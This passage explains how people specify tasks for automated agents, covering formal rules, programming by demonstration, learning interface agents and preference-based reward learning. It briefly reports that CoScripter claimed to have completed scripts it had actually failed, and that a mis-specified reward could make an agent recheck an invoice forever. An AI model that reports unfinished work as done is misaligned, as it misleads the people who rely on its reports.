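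Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but translating the symbols into indented English or drawing a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They did especially badly when the specification allowed a losing plan. To spot one, they had to find a sequence of moves that obeyed every line and still lost, so the experiment tested more than their understanding of the symbols. But someone approving an agent's instructions has to do the same kind of search. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

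### Stating the result and synthesising the rules

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, let people say what should always or never be true and had a program work out the rules. Their example is a window that should be closed when it rains. The obvious rule is "if it begins to rain, close the window". But somebody may open the window during the rain, or another rule may. The user of AutoTap instead states that the window should always be closed while it is raining, which the system turns into the formula G(raining → window closed). It then produces two rules:

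- If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window.
- If the window opens while it is raining, close the window.

To find out what people would want to state, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 smart device owners for ten statements each. Nearly all the statements fit one of seven templates, such as "[event] should never happen while [state]". AutoTap's users fill in a template by clicking, so they never see the logic.

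AutoTap synthesizes the rules in three steps. It first combines a model of the devices with the formula to map every sequence of events that breaks the property. It then finds the transitions that lead to a lasting violation. Finally, it adds rules that fire at those transitions and immediately end the violation, so the window may still open in the rain, but only for a moment. The rules must also leave acceptable behaviour alone, so they can't keep the window shut in sunny weather, and they must be possible to carry out, so they can't require the system to stop the rain.

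In a second study, 78 people each did seven tasks from a set of 14, using either AutoTap's interface or an ordinary rule interface. On every task, a larger share of people succeeded with AutoTap, and the difference was statistically significant for five tasks. One task involved a robot vacuum cleaner that got stuck on the curtain's drawstring whenever the curtains were open. A complete solution takes two rules, one for when the curtains open while the vacuum is running and one for when the vacuum starts while the curtains are open. Under 5 percent of the people writing rules produced both, while over 55 percent of those stating a property in AutoTap solved the task.

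Some participants stated the wrong property, however. They said the open curtain and the running robot should "always occur together", so the robot would start whenever someone opened the curtain. On two other tasks, nearly everyone failed with either interface. Zhang and colleagues based the tasks on statements from their first study. This choice probably favoured AutoTap, and they warn against generalising from the proportion of tasks on which it did better. McCall, Zeng and colleagues, in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 people on writing such policies. In some scenarios over 90 percent wrote a suitable policy, and in others nobody did.

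The owner could say "a payment should only happen when the delivery note is on file", but an agent that never paid anyone would satisfy that. So she adds "payment should always happen within 30 days of the invoice". If the goods arrive 31 days after the invoice, the agent can't obey both. AutoTap reports when no set of rules can guarantee everything the user asked for, and leaves the user to decide what to give up. This report is useful even if the owner never runs the rules, because she may not have noticed that her two wishes could conflict.

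### Why no list of exceptions is complete

AutoTap's guarantee depends on its model of the devices, which assumes that every action succeeds immediately. If the window jams, the rule to close it will run, but the window will stay open and let the rain in. Zhang and colleagues say manufacturers would have to supply more accurate models, but even those would be incomplete.

An action has its usual effect only under certain conditions, and nobody can list them all. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. "Pay the supplier" works if the bank's system is running, the account isn't frozen, the supplier still exists and no court has ordered the owner to pay the supplier's creditors instead. People manage by assuming things are normal until they notice a sign to the contrary. A machine using the logic McCarthy hoped for could do the same, but it would still have to recognise the sign.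 The script has no test for a court order, so it would pay even if the order were attached to the email.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose someone specifies formally that paying Harris reduces the bank balance. In ordinary logic, this doesn't imply that Harris's address, the other orders and the wages stay the same, so someone has to add that. With 20 actions and 100 facts, there are 2,000 pairs to consider, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't change the fact.

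Logicians have since found compact ways to say that a fact stays the same unless some action changes it. People seem to assume this without being told. Some of Greenman and colleagues' students wrote formulas as if a light would stay on or off until the formula changed it, but LTL lets anything the formula doesn't mention change at every step. The logicians' compact methods work only if someone has listed each action's effects correctly. If nobody has recorded that an early payment can leave too little for wages, the machine will conclude that the wages can still be paid.

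The usual defence against unforeseen exceptions is a catch-all, such as the script's "otherwise, forward the email to the owner". This is worth having, but it catches only the cases that fail a test, so it missed the invoice in euros, which passed all four.

### Rules that language models write

A language model can now write the rule or script from the owner's description, so she no longer has to work with menus or symbols. Research on temporal logic is also moving toward translation by language models. *ReasonSTL* trains a model to translate plain language into signal temporal logic with the help of software tools. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) reports that engineers already use language models to help translate requirements for physical systems such as railways, but warns that the models make errors and need accurate human supervision.

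Models have improved since mid-2025, so they probably make fewer translation errors now. Human supervision is harder to improve. Siu and colleagues' participants were doing this kind of supervision, and they did worse than someone who approved everything. Even a model that made no translation errors would have to choose a meaning for "if it is between 3 and 4 pm, turn the lights on", and it could choose one that leaves them on all night.

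The owner is more likely to catch this if she sees a consequence of the rule as well as the rule itself. Huang and Cakmak suggested in 2015 that interfaces should warn people when a sustained action won't undo itself, and offer to create the second rule that would undo it. At the time, designers had to anticipate each such case, but a language model could write "the lights will stay on after 4:00, is that right?" for rules that no designer had thought about. Whether people would answer such questions well would need to be tested.

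### What scripts still do better

A script has advantages over an agent that decides afresh each time, no matter who writes the script. The owner and her accountant can read it before it runs. The evidence on misreading suggests that neither will foresee everything it does, but they can easily see some things in the text, such as the limit of 500 and that no line changes a supplier's bank details. Software can also inspect formal instructions. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau* presents a method for checking whether a set of timed requirements can all be true together, which nobody can do reliably for a page of ordinary prose.

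A script also does the same thing every time it is given the same email and records, so the owner can run it on last year's invoices with the payment step switched off and compare the results with what she paid. If it gets the Dutch invoice wrong, adding one line about currency corrects every later invoice of that kind. A language-model agent may handle two identical invoices differently, and a correction to its instructions may not carry over to the next case.

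In the break-even formula, a script has a high initial effort F, because someone has to write and test it, but it can bring the checking time c close to zero for cases like those she has tested. It suits the rent, which is the same amount to the same landlord every month. She would still have to check supplier invoices, because the next one may be in euros or two boxes short.

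## Showing the task: programming by demonstration

Someone who can't write a script for a job can often still do the job. With programming by demonstration, the owner would process two or three invoices herself, and the software would work out from them how to handle the rest.

The crudest form of programming by demonstration is the macro recorder in many office programs, which stores a series of keystrokes and replays them. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, point out that a macro recorder can't number a shopping list, because the text to insert changes from line to line. Software that generalises has to work out which parts of a demonstration should change. Suppose someone creates a file called expenses.doc and opens it. They may have meant "open the file named expenses.doc" or "open the most recently created file". Both fit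 what they did, but they give different results once a newer file exists.

### From one example to a rule

Lau and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Record the state of the application before and after each action.
2. Keep every program that would have produced the same changes, out of all those the designers allowed for.
3. Generalise by running these programs on a new case.
4. Predict the action that has the most weight behind it.
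5. Let the person accept or correct the prediction, and drop every program that disagrees with the answer.

The set of surviving programs is called a version space. If H is the set of possible rules and D the set of examples, each pairing an input i with an output o, then

**VS = {h in H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D}**

Suppose the software can check an email attachment's sender, month of arrival and file type. The owner saves a PDF, sent by Harris in March, to a folder called "To pay". Her rule might depend on any combination of the three features or on none, so eight (2³) rules fit this example. They include "save whatever Harris sends", "save whatever comes in March", "save every PDF" and "save every attachment". Further examples eliminate some of them.

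| Attachment she saves | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| PDF from Harris, March | All eight |
| PDF from De Vries, March | March PDFs; anything in March; any PDF; everything |
| PDF from Okafor, April | Any PDF; everything |

Before she saves the De Vries file, four of the eight rules would save it and the four that require Harris would not. If the rules have equal weight, the software puts the probability of saving at 50 percent. Once she saves the file, the software discards the four Harris rules. After the third example, two rules are left. Nothing else she saves can eliminate the rule "everything", so the software has to see her leave an attachment unsaved.

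Settling on a rule with confidence can take many examples. By a standard bound that Lau and colleagues use, m examples are enough if

m > (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. For eight rules, with ε and δ both at 5 percent, this comes to 102 examples drawn at random. That is a worst-case figure, but users in Lau and colleagues' study didn't want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice. The software therefore has to rely on its designers' assumptions about which rules are likely.

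These assumptions can be wrong. In one run of their text editor, SMARTedit, a user wants to delete all the comments from a web page's code, so she moves the cursor to the first comment and deletes it. Her cursor movement could mean "go to row 4, column 21", "go forward 42 characters", "go to the next comment marker" or "go to the end of the word 'sample'", which came just before the comment. The designers had made five-letter search strings the most likely, so SMARTedit's first guess, with a probability of 36 percent, was to look for the next "ample", which it found at the end of "example". The user rejected this. The second guess, at 26 percent, was correct, and by the third comment SMARTedit gave the correct move a probability of 93 percent.

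### Why three systems failed to catch on

In *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008), Lau looked back at SMARTedit and two other systems, Sheepdog and CoScripter, and blamed poor usability for much of their failure to spread. Lau drew on user studies and informal feedback but gave no counts, so it isn't clear how common each problem was.

All three systems had to learn from very few examples, and SMARTedit also had no good way to handle a bad example. If a user made a mistake while demonstrating, or wanted something the system couldn't express, no program fitted all the examples, so SMARTedit stopped making predictions and the user had to start again. Some mistakes, such as overshooting with the cursor and coming back, did no harm because SMARTedit compared states and ignored the keystrokes in between.

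In the invoice example, the set of possible rules can collapse even if the owner makes no mistake. Suppose that after saving Harris's PDF, she leaves another March PDF from Harris in her inbox because it is a quote. All eight rules would have saved it, so her choice rules out all of them. This happens because her actual rule, "save invoices", was not among the eight.

Sheepdog learned system administration tasks, such as repairing a laptop's network settings, from recordings of several experts. It stored what it learned as a statistical model that nobody could read, so the only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. If a procedure did the wrong thing, the only remedy was to record another demonstration and retrain the model. Administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau observes that users soon lose faith in even a 99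 percent accurate system if its errors can be destructive.

CoScripter recorded web tasks as a list of plain-text steps that users could read and edit. But it used rules of thumb to interpret each step, and misinterpreting one in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong. CoScripter would then report that it had completed the script, and few users watched closely enough to notice that it hadn't done the task. An owner who saw that message would assume that Harris had been paid.

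Some users also found these systems more trouble than they were worth. They felt that simple edits were quicker by hand than in SMARTedit, and several complained that finding the right CoScripter script took longer than doing the task. Paynter (2000), in *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration*, had similarly found that people could automate repetitive tasks with a tool called Familiar but tended to choose it only when the alternatives were unsuitable or unavailable.

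### How errors add up over a long task

CoScripter's scripts went wrong partly because they had many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from an error, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Twenty steps is a modest length, since people's demonstrations of computer tasks averaged 32 to 35 actions in *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of agents that learn from screen recordings.

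| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps succeed | All 33 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 18% |
| 99% | 82% | 72% |

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. In practice errors probably cluster, because an agent that can't interpret one supplier's invoice may make several errors on it. Clustering leaves more of the others free of errors. In the extreme case, an agent gets every step wrong on 5 percent of invoices and every step right on the rest. Its accuracy per step is still 95 percent, but it now completes 95 percent of the invoices.

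An agent that can recover from errors is also more likely to finish the task. If it notices and repairs four out of five errors, a 5 percent error rate per step becomes 1 percent, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 percent. But it has to notice the error, and the error has to be reversible, which a mistaken payment may not be. Demonstrations without mistakes give little help with this, because they don't show how to recover from one.

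### How people demonstrate

Software can reuse a demonstration more widely if the person divides the task into parts. In *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do this without being told to. They asked 28 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to teach a robot arm to mix soil for plants by moving the arm themselves. Participants could record a whole mixture as one movement, or record smaller sub-tasks and combine them. Without prompting, only 10 of the 28 used any sub-tasks.

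The researchers then tried five sets of demonstrations on ten tasks, seven of which were new to the robot. With recordings of whole mixtures, the robot solved only the three tasks that people had taught it. When participants had recorded a separate demonstration for each material, such as "scoop and pour sand", the robot could make new recipes and solved seven tasks, but it failed when someone moved the pots. With demonstrations that also separated scooping from pouring, it solved all ten.

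Training helped, but most kinds left many participants unable to divide the task well enough for the robot to cope with moved pots. After reading instructions that used cooking eggs as an example, 24 of the 28 participants divided the task somehow, but only 7 met that standard. In a second experiment with 24 new people, 3 of the 12 who watched a video about a related task met it, as did 7 of the 12 who received written instructions with diagrams and saw what the robot would do with their earlier teaching. All 24 succeeded after watching an expert teach part of the soil task itself, but that video always came last, so practice may have contributed.

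A third experiment in *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots* (Moorman, Singh and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of practice. Another 28 people taught the robot four jobs, such as setting a table and packing a box, and watched an expert's solution after each. Their scores improved significantly after the first job. People who did the soil task second or fourth did about as well as those who had watched the soil video, but the result for those who did it third was inconclusive. This suggests that practice with feedback on other jobs can probably replace a tutorial on the job itself, although each comparison included few people because the 28 were split into four groups.

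Gopalan and colleagues suspect that people struggled because a continuous arm movement has no obvious points at which to divide it. Work on a computer is made up of separate clicks and windows, so the owner may find it easier to divide. She could still record "process the Harris invoice" as a single routine that she can't reuse for De Vries.

### What a demonstration leaves out

When the owner pays Harris, a recording shows her opening the delivery note and then making the payment. It doesn't show her comparing the quantities, which she does in her head. McDaniel, in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, calls such information hidden state, and warns that people often don't realise a behaviour depends on it, or assume it is obvious. McDaniel's remedy is to let users give hints. In Gamut, a system for building games by demonstration, a user can draw an arrow to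 stand for a spaceship's speed and highlight it when it matters. The owner might highlight the number of boxes on the delivery note in the same way. McDaniel argues that the user is still programming, because if she doesn't know how a behaviour works, the system won't be able to infer it.

A demonstration also follows only one path. If Harris delivered all twelve boxes, the recording doesn't show whether the owner would have withheld payment for a short delivery or never counts the boxes. She could demonstrate both cases, but demonstrating every exception would be laborious. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby's *Characterizing PBD Systems* describes early systems that left other cases until they came up. A drawing program called Metamouse, for example, would report that it couldn't find a box of the right size and ask the user what to do. This works only if the software can tell that something is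 different, and an agent that hasn't learned to count boxes won't stop when two are missing.

Reasons are harder still to demonstrate. Cypher and colleagues give the example of someone who selects an object because it is not red. Examples of what not to do can help. In *Ergodic imitation* (2021), a study of robot teaching with 24 participants, a mixture of good and bad demonstrations conveyed more about a task than the same amount of good ones alone. The owner would need a practice account to demonstrate a bad payment.

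People also break the rules of good teaching without noticing. Cypher and colleagues mention someone who wants to teach a program to make text bold and italic, but demonstrates on text that is already bold and so only adds the italics. Similarly, the owner may skip checking the bank details because she checked them yesterday. She may also file one invoice before paying it and the next after paying it, or stop to answer an unrelated email. The software then has to work out which of these differences matter.

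### Learning workflows from recordings

Language models let software generalise from a recording without choosing among rules that designers set out in advance. A model can describe the recording in words and use general knowledge to guess that the files in "To pay" are invoices. Raw clicks and keystrokes are still hard to learn from, so *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes a method that divides recordings into segments and labels each with a sub-goal. These labelled segments supply the structure that most of the robot's teachers left out. *UI-Mate* (2026) applies the idea to a single recorded workflow. A model groups the actions into named subtasks, which the user can revise, and the agent is given the recorded steps for its current subtask.

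Other researchers use demonstrations that people have already posted online. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer a user's action from the screens before and after it, then used it to extract over 53,000 action sequences from internet videos of people using computers. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes agents that consult video tutorials while they work. A tutorial can teach an agent how the owner's accounting software works, but it won't include her rule about delivery notes.

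Commercial products now include recording. In June 2026, OpenAI released *Record & Replay*, which turns one demonstration on a Mac into a "skill" that its Codex agent can reuse. According to Times of AI, a skill covers when to use it, what inputs it needs, what steps to take and how to tell when the job is finished. OpenAI's announcement describes the skill as "inspectable, editable", so users can correct it, which they could not do in Sheepdog. Anthropic offers a similar feature for Claude.

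*Work2Skill* measures how much such skills help. The researchers collected 350 successful demonstrations and had a model turn each into written instructions, using the screen images, video and input logs. They told the model to replace details specific to each example with general descriptions, and to keep the rules, the order of dependent steps and the checks for completion. Agents then attempted the tasks with and without these skills. The table covers 64 tasks from a benchmark of personal and office work, and 64 variants that changed details such as the destination and date of a flight. It counts only the tasks on which agents earned full marks.

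| Model | Original tasks, no skill | Original tasks, with skill | Changed tasks, no skill | Changed tasks, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The skills helped every model on both sets, so they carried over to new details within the same application. With them, GPT-5.5 completed 16 more of the original tasks but only 6 more of the variants, which suggests that some of its benefit was specific to the demonstrated case. On another 286 computer tasks, success rates rose less, by 1.4 to 7.7 percentage points.

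Even with a skill made from a successful demonstration of the same task, the best model fully completed only half of the original tasks. It took 36 steps on average. If it never recovered from an error, that success rate would correspond to about 98 percent accuracy per step. Its average score was 86 out of 100, so most of its failures were probably partial, but a partial failure can still cause problems, as when an agent pays an invoice and doesn't enter it in the accounts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 date from spring 2026, and newer models may well do better.

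The quality of the written skill also mattered. Guidance that an earlier method had produced from the same recordings reduced Opus 4.8's successes on the original tasks from 27 to 22. In another case, the agent had to deal with three fallback restaurants before booking a restaurant for ten people. With guidance from either of two earlier methods, GPT-5.5 made the main booking, left the fallbacks unfinished and scored 55 out of 100. With the *Work2Skill* instructions, which placed the final confirmation after the fallbacks, GPT-5.5 scored 100.

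The researchers kept only complete and successful recordings, so their results don't show how well a model copes with an owner who skips a check or stops to answer an email. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older business software, warns that screen recordings may miss keyboard shortcuts, off-screen typing and things experts take for granted. Its researchers treat recordings as "workflow-capture aids, not correctness oracles" and specify the goal and the tests of success separately. The owner could do something similar by recording one ordinary payment, opening the resulting skill and adding "if any boxes are missing, ask me before paying".

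## Letting the agent learn preferences

The owner can add "if any boxes are missing, ask me" to a skill because she knows that rule. She may have no rule for how soon to chase a late supplier, but she decides this every week, and software can learn from her decisions. It can do this with a preference model, a function learned from a person's choices or ratings that scores actions or outcomes by how much the person would like them. The software records her choices, fits the model to them as closely as possible, and in a new case picks the option with the highest score. A preference model can tolerate some inconsistency in her choices, whereas in SMARTedit a single contradictory example could eliminate every candidate program.

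### Agents for mail and meetings

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok built agents at MIT that learn by watching a user work for weeks or months. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) describes two examples, a mail clerk and a calendar manager. Maes and Kozierok thought that writing rules demanded too much insight and effort from users. Having engineers enter all the knowledge in advance also took a great deal of work, and the resulting agent couldn't adapt to anyone's habits.

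The mail clerk stores each message along with what the user did with it. It describes the message by features such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied. For a new message, it finds the few stored situations most like it (five, for example) and scores each action the user took in them:

**score(action) = sum of 1/d**

Here d is the distance between the new situation and a stored one in which the user took that action. Features that have predicted the user's actions well count for more in the distance. If the user usually files messages by sender, two messages from different senders are far apart.

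Suppose the same method handles a new invoice from De Vries. Of the five most similar invoices, the owner paid three at once, at distances 2, 4 and 4, and held two, at distances 1 and 2. Paying scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and holding scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The agent predicts that she will hold the new invoice, even though she paid three of the five at once.

The agent also calculates how confident it is, and the user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent makes a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report. Users can set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are hard to reverse, which for the owner would include any payment. The agent can explain a suggestion by showing similar earlier cases. The user can also teach the agent directly by inventing an example, such as a message with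 only the sender filled in, and dragging it to the right folder.

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, tested seven calendar agents on several months of invented meeting requests. They based the simulated users mostly on real people in a research group and described each situation by 32 features. Over time, the agents made far fewer wrong predictions. Their confidence in correct predictions began to rise, while their confidence in wrong ones stayed low. One agent had an easier job because it saw many separate but similar requests, a result of its user's dislike of weekly meetings. Simulated users are more consistent than people, and Maes and Kozierok expected agents to take longer to learn from real users.

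At about the same time, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a calendar assistant that predicted details such as a meeting's place, length and day of the week. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the system. According to Kozierok and Maes, the group's early results showed that learning assistants often did better than hand-coded ones.

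Maes and Kozierok said their approach requires work that is repetitive, or there is no pattern to learn, and that different people do differently, or designers could program it once for everybody. Filing mail meets both conditions. It also suits a learning agent because the facts that matter are mostly visible in the message, a mistake takes a second to correct, and one message in the wrong folder doesn't affect the next. A new agent still has few examples to learn from. MIT News reported in 1995 that Maes's group was developing agents that could check what other users' agents would do and learn over time which were good sources.

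### Why adding up scores ignores order

Paying an invoice takes several actions, and the simplest way to extend the method is to score each action and add up the scores. If checking the delivery scores 3 and paying scores 5, the total is 8 whichever comes first. Even if the owner chose to check first a thousand times, the model couldn't represent her preference, because a sum is the same in any order.

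Many systems give later steps less weight, which makes order matter, though not necessarily in the way she wants. If the second step counts for 90 percent of its score, checking first gets 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 and paying first gets 5 + 2.7 = 7.7. The agent now pays first, because the total is higher when the higher-scoring action comes early. She could reverse this by scoring checking above paying, but she cares about the check only because of the payment.

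A better fix is to let an action's score depend on what the agent has already done. Paying could score 5 after a check and −20 before one. "Check, then pay" still gets 8, while "pay, then check" gets −17. However, the model then has many more cases to learn. The table shows how many there are for a job in which the agent does every step exactly once.

| What the score depends on | Cases with 5 steps | Cases with 10 steps |
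|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 5 | 10 |
| The action and which steps are done | 80 | 5,120 |
| The action and the exact order of the steps done | 325 | 9,864,100 |

These figures leave out the supplier, the amount and everything else about the invoice. A model doesn't need an example of every case if it can generalise from similar ones, but then its designers have to make assumptions about which cases are similar.

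The software could instead treat each complete order of the steps as one option and ask the owner to rank the options. Five steps have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, which can be ranked in 120! ways. In the worst case, each yes-or-no comparison leaves at least half of the remaining rankings, so a full ranking takes at least log₂(120!), or about 660, comparisons. At ten seconds each, she would need nearly two hours.

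She doesn't need the full ranking. Finding her favourite takes 119 comparisons. If she cares only about which steps come before which others, ten questions are enough, one for each pair of steps, such as "should the check come before the payment?" This assumption fails if, for instance, she wants the check first for new suppliers but doesn't mind paying first for old ones.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

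In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number for each step that normally depends only on the current state, the action, and possibly the next state. The state is the designers' chosen description of the situation. Researchers call such a reward Markov, meaning that it doesn't depend on how the agent reached the current state.

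Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards can't capture every goal, though many researchers assume that a reward of some kind can. In the paper's simplest example, an agent whose state is its position on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes those four ways of behaving better than all the others.

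A filing task shows why. Suppose the owner doesn't care whether the agent files invoices by date or by supplier, as long as it treats Harris and De Vries the same way. A Markov reward amounts to four numbers:

| | File by date | File by supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | a | b |
| De Vries | c | d |

The two consistent methods earn a + c and b + d. The two mixed methods earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so whatever numbers she chooses, at least one mixed method earns at least as much as one of the consistent methods she wants.

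Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express, whether they defined a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of sequences of actions. They also drew sets of acceptable behaviours at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

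They also give an efficient method that either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The method requires a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a company's suppliers and bank. Even a small doubt about the environment can matter, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

The usual reply is that the state left out relevant facts. If it includes how the agent filed the last invoice, a reward for filing the next one the same way solves the filing problem. On the grid, the state would have to include the direction of the last move. This reply is correct, and the theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because numbers can express the preference once the state contains the relevant facts. But putting the whole history into the state brings back the millions of cases in the table, which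 is one reason Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards.

One compromise is a reward machine, which tracks the stage a task has reached and gives different rewards at each stage. The invoices might need only two stages, "not yet checked" and "checked". Another is a formula in temporal logic, which can state the order directly. Somebody still has to know which parts of the history matter in both cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) works out exactly when Markov rewards suffice for three other kinds of task, in which people balance several objectives, care about risk, or care about what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an owner cares about risk if they would accept slower payments to avoid a small chance of failing to pay wages.

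### Comparing whole attempts

The software can show the owner two recordings of an agent at work, called trajectories, and let her pick the one she prefers, so she doesn't have to put a number on any step. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. She can choose the recording in which the agent checks first, even if she has never thought about what a check is worth.

The software usually still learns a reward for each step, so it needs an assumption about how her choices depend on those rewards. The standard one is that she probably prefers the recording with the higher score, and that the probability grows with the difference:

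**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))**

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 88 percent if A's score is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the step rewards to make the choices she actually made as probable as possible.

In most of this research, a recording's score S is its partial return, the sum of the rewards for the steps shown. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge recordings differently. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the car hits anything, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

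Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When luck plays no part,

**regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))**

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from that point. Suppose every step costs 1, a correctly finished invoice earns 50, and the agent is four steps from finishing. V(start) is then 50 − 4 = 46. In clip A the agent opens the order and the delivery note, which leaves two steps, so V(end) is 48. In clip B it opens two irrelevant folders and V(end) is still 46.

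| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clip A: opens the order and the delivery note | −2 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |
| Clip B: opens two irrelevant folders | −2 | 46 − (−2 + 46) = 2 |

The owner should be indifferent under partial return, but under regret there is an 88 percent chance that she prefers A. The two assumptions would agree if both recordings ran from the same start to the end of the job and no luck was involved. But recordings of whole jobs take a long time to watch, and real jobs involve luck. For example, an agent may pay without checking, and the goods may happen to arrive anyway. Partial return then ranks the careless payment higher because it saved a step, while a regret model that allows for chance ranks the check higher.

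Knox and colleagues tested which assumption fits people better. They taught volunteers a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, then collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned under that assumption led to better driving. But the researchers had told the volunteers what everything in the game was worth and removed anyone who understood it poorly, so the result concerns how people apply a known scale of values, which the owner doesn't have. Regret also assumes that the person can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful if she doesn't know why the agent opened a particular folder.

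*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what software learns when it relies on a wrong assumption about how people judge. If people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by partial return, the numbers it learns measure how much worse each action was than the best one available at that moment, rather than reward.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to get people to compare clips as the software assumes they do, rather than changing the assumption to fit people. Showing people the calculated partial return or regret worked well, but it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked well, but in a follow-up, the training for one of them didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because people were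 tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases, so the owner's answer may depend on whether the software asks which result she likes better or which agent made better decisions.

### Which step earned the preference

Suppose she prefers recording A to recording B. Unlike in B, the agent in A checked before paying, wrote a politer email and filed the invoice by supplier. Her choice shows only that she prefers these three differences combined, and the software could attribute her preference entirely to the email. Comparisons with other combinations can separate the three. But if the agents that check first also always write polite emails, no number of such comparisons can separate checking from politeness. The software could show her recordings that differ in a single step, though choosing good questions is itself a problem.

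Knox and colleagues prove that under partial return, even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine which behavior the owner wants. One of their examples adds a constant to every step's reward. An agent that gets −1 per step tries to finish quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the agent does best by never finishing and might recheck the same invoice forever. The constant cancels out in comparisons between clips of the same length, so the owner's choices fit both rewards equally well. The problem also appeared in their grid games, where learning by partial return did catastrophically badly without a workaround.

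Another of their examples concerns risk. Suppose paying before delivery gives her an even chance of saving some money or losing $10. On average, the gamble is worth taking if the saving is $11 but not if it is $9. In both cases, though, she prefers the saving to no gamble and no gamble to the loss, so the agent can't learn from her choices between outcomes whether to take the gamble. She would have to compare the decisions themselves, before knowing how they would turn out.

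Most preference training for language models avoids these difficulties because people compare single responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the competing assumptions are nearly equivalent for one-step choices. To their knowledge, training does not yet commonly use preferences over interactions with many turns. A model can therefore learn a good deal about which replies people like without learning the order in which they would want the steps of a long task done.

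### Learning limits for a whole task

A preference model can also learn what limits a person would set on a task and leave the steps to a planner. Haije (2019), in *Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents*, tried this in a small pilot for a master's thesis at Radboud University. Three participants set limits for a simulated reconnaissance drone in 128 scenarios, one for each combination of seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it was night and whether a tank was nearby. In each, they chose seven settings, including the drone's speed, how often it should report and whether it could fly over a village.

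Haije trained separate models for each participant and each setting on three quarters of the scenarios and tested them on the rest, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Models that received the facts about the scenario averaged 0.95, while those that didn't averaged 0.60 with a nearest-neighbour method, similar to the mail clerk's, and 0.54 with decision trees. A model without those facts can only predict the same setting every time, so the gap shows that the participants wanted different things in different circumstances, which a fixed list of instructions would have missed.

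More than 90 percent of the models improved little after 50 examples. Pooling the participants' data made the predictions worse, with averages between 0.59 and 0.80, because people disagreed about what they wanted. One participant took the water on the map for a small stream and another took it for a large, dangerous lake, so an agent that had learned from one would have served the other badly.

The participants rated the effort of going through all the scenarios at 8.3 out of 10. They felt in control of the drone, but it never flew, so they couldn't find out whether their limits would have produced the flight they had in mind. Because a separate model predicted each setting, the system couldn't learn links between settings, such as allowing a slow flight only when there was plenty of time.

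The owner could divide the invoice job in a similar way. She knows that no payment should go out before the delivery note arrives, so she can write that rule down. A model could learn how many days she waits before chasing each supplier, which she has probably never put into words.

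## Asking in ordinary language

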